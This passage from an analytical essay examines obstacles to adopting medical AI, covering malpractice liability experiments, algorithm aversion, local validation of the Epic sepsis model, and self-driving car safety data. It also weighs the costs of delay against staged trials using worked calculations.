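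In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 and added German participants. German courts appoint independent medical experts whose opinions often decide the case, so the study included doctors from four German academic hospitals.

| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
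|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Gave the nonstandard dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Gave the standard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Gave the nonstandard dose, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In the 2020 results, agreeing with the AI raised a doctor's rating by 1.22 points regardless of the dose given, and giving the standard dose raised it by 0.68 points regardless of the AI's advice. Standard care did protect doctors, as Price and colleagues argued, but following the AI protected them more. Doctors who received nonstandard advice were rated higher for following it than for rejecting it.

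The effects were much smaller among American adults in 2023, when agreeing with the AI raised ratings by 0.42 points and giving the standard dose raised them by 0.29. Ratings for following nonstandard advice and for rejecting it were now statistically equivalent. The later study worded its question slightly differently, which may explain part of the change.

If courts judged following the rule and rejecting it by the same standard, the incentive in the earlier example would reverse. If one death in ten led to liability in both cases, doctors who followed the rule would lose three lawsuits and those who rejected it would lose four.

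That conclusion rests on a single cancer story with no competing expert witnesses and no jury discussion. The hospital in the story also used its AI system routinely, which the first hospital to adopt a learned rule could not claim. Tobia and colleagues note that people's idea of what is reasonable depends partly on what seems common. *How Much Can Potential Jurors Tell Us About Liability* (2021) notes that liability is also likely to influence the hospitals that install AI tools and the developers who create them.

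A hospital might hesitate to adopt a system because its output can become evidence against staff. Medicine@Brown (2025) describes an experiment in which mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. Half sided with the patient when an AI system had also missed the bleed, and notably more did when the AI had found it. Telling jurors how often the AI's negative results were wrong made them more favourable to the radiologist. When both had missed the bleed, this information reduced the share siding with the patient from half to a third. Measuring a system's error rates may therefore protect a hospital's staff as well as its patients. In a related study that Penn State reported in March 2026, perceptions of liability also depended on how the AI fitted into the doctor's workflow.

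Real cases are only beginning to appear. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a September 2026 opinion article, which says the body handling negligence claims against England's National Health Service has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor.

### Unclear responsibility

Doctors may also hold back from using AI because they don't know who would be held responsible for a mistake. In *Generative artificial intelligence in medicine*, a survey of UK general practitioners, one doctor asked "who will take the blame????" and another thought AI would be more welcome without the litigation risk. Doctors interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a study of psychiatric care, disagreed about whether they, their institution or the developer would be liable for a flawed recommendation.

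According to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, most legal experts think the professional remains responsible for the final decision when AI only assists, although patients might sue the hospital as well. If such tools become part of standard care, doctors could also be held liable for ignoring them.

Delay caused by this uncertainty produces no evidence about whether the policy works. An organisation can remove some of the uncertainty with little effort by naming the person responsible for the procedure before a trial starts and stating in writing that it will support staff who follow the advice or record a reason for overriding it. The statement would not bind a court, but staff would know their employer's position.

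### Aversion to algorithms after visible errors

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey described what they called *algorithm aversion*. In their experiments, people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts, including its mistakes, were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even if they had seen it outperform a human forecaster.

Losing confidence in a program after an error can be reasonable, because the program may repeat its mistake in every hospital that uses it, whereas one doctor's mistake is weak evidence about other doctors. The reaction becomes harmful when people judge the program only by its errors and forget that the alternative also makes errors.

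Later evidence suggests that algorithm aversion is less general than it seemed. Tobia and colleagues point out that participants gave the highest ratings to doctors who had followed the AI, even though its advice had harmed the patient in those versions of the story. This test is only indirect, because participants judged a doctor rather than choosing whether to rely on the AI themselves. In the experiment by Morey and colleagues, nurses and nursing students themselves followed predictions that were badly wrong.

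Fear of a public backlash may delay adoption more than staff aversion to automated decisions does, because an early scandal could end a programme that would have saved lives.

### The cost of checking a system locally

A system that works in one hospital may need different settings in another, or may not work there at all. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, showed that these differences can be large for the second version of the Epic Sepsis Model, from the medical records company Epic Systems. The model scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100, and hospitals choose the score that triggers an alert.

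The University of Michigan had to set the model's threshold at 14 to flag 60% of the patients who developed sepsis, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta could flag the same share with a threshold of 37. Each site had already adjusted the model to its own past patients. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have flagged fewer than 60% of its sepsis patients and would not have known without checking.

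Patients also differed between hospitals in ways that changing the threshold could not correct for. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour unless the result of a common blood test is available. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the definition of sepsis within that hour and without that result, compared with 10% at Emory.

The time needed for a local check depends on the size of the hospital. To measure a detection rate of about 60% to within 5 percentage points, a hospital needs

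1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 0.05² ≈ 370 sepsis cases

Emory recorded 1,880 cases in two months, so it could have collected that many in less than two weeks. At the study's average rate of sepsis, 3.3% of patient visits, a hospital with 10,000 visits a year would need about 13 months. It would also need someone able to extract and analyse the records. Small hospitals could pool their data, but pooling would hide the differences between sites that make local checks necessary.

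This cost does not always lead to delay. Wong, Currey and colleagues say that health systems commonly introduce such tools without testing them on their own patients.

### The case for going slowly

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) argues that safety is a major reason why AI spreads slowly in high-consequence work. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled a list of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or the mistreatment of children. Most relied on statistical techniques that were decades old. Complex models are harder to validate because testers cannot easily anticipate every condition in which people will use them.

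Narayanan and Kapoor add that experience accumulates slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself for a few hours, and its losses harmed nobody. Developers of self-driving cars also relied on practice, using data from driving to improve the software. But safety limited how much they could expand at each step, so the process took more than two decades. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, an organisation that skipped the slow steps would also lose what it would have learned from them.

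They expect slow adoption to remain normal in safety-critical work, and think much of the regulation that enforces it is necessary. But they acknowledge credible concerns that rules for high-risk AI may have become too burdensome.

The history of electrification suggests that safety concerns don't fully explain slow adoption. Electric power had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work. Hospitals also have to change rotas, training and software before they can use a new policy. These changes take time whether or not the policy is safe, and the delay alone doesn't make it safer.

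### The case against waiting for near-perfection

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American policy institute, estimated how many lives could be lost by delaying self-driving cars. Their report, *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), compares road deaths under 500 possible futures. In one example, Americans can buy self-driving cars from 2020, when the cars are 10% safer than the average driver. The cars become about 90% safer by 2035 and have saved 1.1 million lives by 2070. In another, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People adopt them faster, but the cars have saved only 580,000 lives by 2070.

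The 20-year delay in releasing self-driving cars leads to 520,000 more deaths, or about 26,000 for each year of waiting. People keep driving during that time, and human drivers killed more than 37,000 people on American roads in 2016. Self-driving cars also improve with experience, so the delay slows their improvement. Releasing them early saved more lives in the long run in every future that Kalra and Groves examined.

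The model depends on someone being able to tell when a car is 10% safer. Testing this directly would be extremely slow. At about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the rate used earlier for American drivers, it would take roughly 70 billion miles to show a 10% reduction in deaths with 80% power. A regulator who tried to release cars as soon as they were 10% safer could easily release cars more dangerous than human drivers.

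Kalra and Groves acknowledge that there was no accepted way to measure whether a car had reached a given level of safety. Kalra also warned that a backlash after one crash could stop the industry, and thought the right answer probably lay between the two extremes. (RAND discloses that her husband worked in the self-driving industry, and says that he and his employers did not influence the study.)

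### What the crash record adds

Waymo, which runs robotaxis in five American urban areas, reports that its cars drove 271 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. By its count, they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death (55 fewer) and 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed (357 fewer) than average human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same areas.

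These figures imply about 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, the percentage is uncertain, but a true reduction of less than 85% would be unlikely to produce this result. If the same rates held elsewhere, every 100 million miles driven by people instead of Waymo's cars would add about 20 serious crashes.

Waymo made the comparison itself, although Quartz (2026) reports that the research has passed peer review. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* examined 11 kinds of crash and found no statistically significant increase in any of them. IIHS, an American road safety institute, provides some independent support. Its analysis, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, counted 64 crashes serious enough to report to police in about 50 million driverless miles.

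Quartz notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, so the results may not apply to rural roads. The cars have also driven too few miles to show much about deaths. Average American drivers would cause about three deaths in the 271 million miles that Waymo's cars have covered. Even if nobody had died in a crash involving the cars, that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles that the rule of three requires to show that the cars are no deadlier than the average driver.

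The crash record strengthens Kalra and Groves's case that delay is harmful, since holding back cars this much safer would lead to many avoidable injuries. But the record does not test their proposal to release cars that are only 10% safer. Waymo started in limited areas and added others over time, which is closer to the gradual process that Narayanan and Kapoor describe. A cautious start may have been worthwhile even if the same caution would now result in more deaths.

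### When waiting is worth it

Suppose a group of hospitals has 200 serious harms a year under established practice, and a learned rule recommends a different treatment. Evidence from past records and expert review suggests a 70% chance that the rule would prevent 40 harms a year and a 30% chance that it would add 60. The group wants to minimise harm over the next ten years.

If it adopts the rule everywhere at once and never reconsiders, it prevents on average

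10 × (0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60) = 100 harms

If it instead waits three years without learning anything, and then adopts the rule, it has seven years of use:

7 × (0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60) = 70 harms

Alternatively, it can use the rule on a random half of its cases for three years and then keep the rule only if it works. It gets half the average effect during the trial. After that, it prevents 40 harms a year if the rule is good and returns to established practice if it is not:

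3 × 0.5 × (0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 60) + 7 × 0.7 × 40 = 15 + 196 = 211 harms

The trial prevents more than twice as many harms as immediate adoption, because the group can abandon a bad rule. The other three-year delay results in 30 more harms and has no benefit.

The calculation assumes that the rule's effect stays constant, harms appear promptly, the trial itself costs nothing, and the group makes the right choice at the end. It also assumes the 70% figure is correct, though that figure is a judgement. If *p* is the chance that the rule is good, the average number of harms prevented is

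immediate adoption: 1,000*p* − 600

three-year trial: 430*p* − 90

The trial does better than immediate adoption when *p* is below about 89%, and better than never using the rule when *p* is above about 21%. Committee members could therefore disagree widely about the rule and still agree to test it.

In this example, it is reasonable to assume that the group makes the right choice. With a good rule, the group would expect about 240 harms among the cases treated under it and 300 among the rest. If it chose whichever treatment had fewer harms, it would be right more than 99% of the time, whether the rule was good or bad. But if it kept the rule only after a statistically significant improvement, it would reject a good rule about 27% of the time, and the average benefit of the trial would fall from 211 to about 159.

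A one-year trial could be even better. Choosing the treatment with fewer harms would then be correct about 93% of the time if the rule was good and 98% if it was bad. The group would make more mistakes than with a longer trial, but it would benefit from its choice for nine years instead of seven and would prevent about 236 harms on average.

With only 20 harms a year, and effects a tenth as large, a three-year trial would correctly identify a good rule about 79% of the time and a bad one about 86% of the time. It would still prevent about 15 harms on average, compared with 10 for immediate adoption. If the harm took five years to appear, a three-year trial would not detect it.

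The group could also wait while another group tested the rule for three years. If the results applied to both, it could then make the right choice, which would prevent 196 harms on average. That is nearly as many as running its own trial would prevent, and none of its patients would be exposed to a bad rule. If it thought the rule had only an even chance of being good, waiting would prevent more harms than running its own trial, 140 compared with 125. But if every hospital reasons this way, nobody runs the trial. This may explain some delays that look like excessive caution, and it is a good argument for funding trials centrally.

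Immediate adoption did badly only because the group never reconsidered. If nothing else affected the number of harms, adopting the rule everywhere for a year and dropping it if harms rose above the previous year's total would prevent about 257 harms on average, more than either trial. In practice, other changes do affect the number of harms, and the group may find it hard to drop the rule.

### The Epic sepsis model

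Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, then tested it on 38,455 hospital stays. It scored 0.63 on the usual measure of predictive skill, not much better than guessing (0.5).

Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%). It still produced alerts for 6,971 patients, but only about one in eight of them had sepsis, and doctors were already treating many of those. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, about one for every 38 patients with an alert.

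Epic had reported scores between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three independent studies covering more than 900,000 cases and found an average score of 0.65. Part of the gap arose because Epic had used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis and when it began, as the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains.

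Another reason was that the model used antibiotic orders to make its predictions. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect sepsis, so a model that uses these orders can look accurate on past records without giving doctors any new information. Narayanan and Kapoor present this as the kind of error that is hard to catch in complex models. But according to Wong, Currey and colleagues, the first version used a form of logistic regression, a fairly simple and long-established technique. A doctor who saw the list of inputs might well have spotted the problem.

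This case also shows that the usual obstacles do not reliably stop weak systems. International guidelines strongly recommend screening hospital patients for sepsis, so hospitals had a reason to want such a tool. An alert only prompts staff to recheck a patient, which hardly departs from standard care and creates little obvious legal risk. A learned treatment rule that contradicted established practice would probably have met much more resistance, even with better evidence.

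A short delay would have been worthwhile. Sepsis usually becomes apparent within days, so a large hospital could have run the model without showing staff its alerts and found out within a few months how many cases it missed. If the model had worked well, the hospital would have lost a few months of useful alerts. Nobody has shown that the first version increased deaths, and the study did not measure its effect on survival. Hospitals adopted it too early in that they relied on it before they had good evidence that it worked.

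Many hospitals were also slow to drop it. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan results, more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first version. By then, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version, which Epic had released in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues published the first independent test of the second version across several health systems in February 2026.

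The second version did better than the first at all four sites, scoring 0.82 to 0.92 compared with 0.65 to 0.84. It still produced many false alarms. Staff would have had to handle about 21 to 35 alerts for every case of sepsis that developed within the next 12 hours.

Early adoption also made the second version harder to evaluate. The researchers would have preferred to run both versions without showing doctors the alerts, but the hospitals already depended on them. The study counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had tested a body fluid for infection, doctors had given them antibiotics, and their organ function had worsened. An alert might lead a doctor to order the tests and antibiotics for a patient whose organ function had worsened for another reason, and the study would then count a false alarm as a correct prediction. Wong, Currey and colleagues think the effect was probably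 small, because the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after hospitals introduced the new version.
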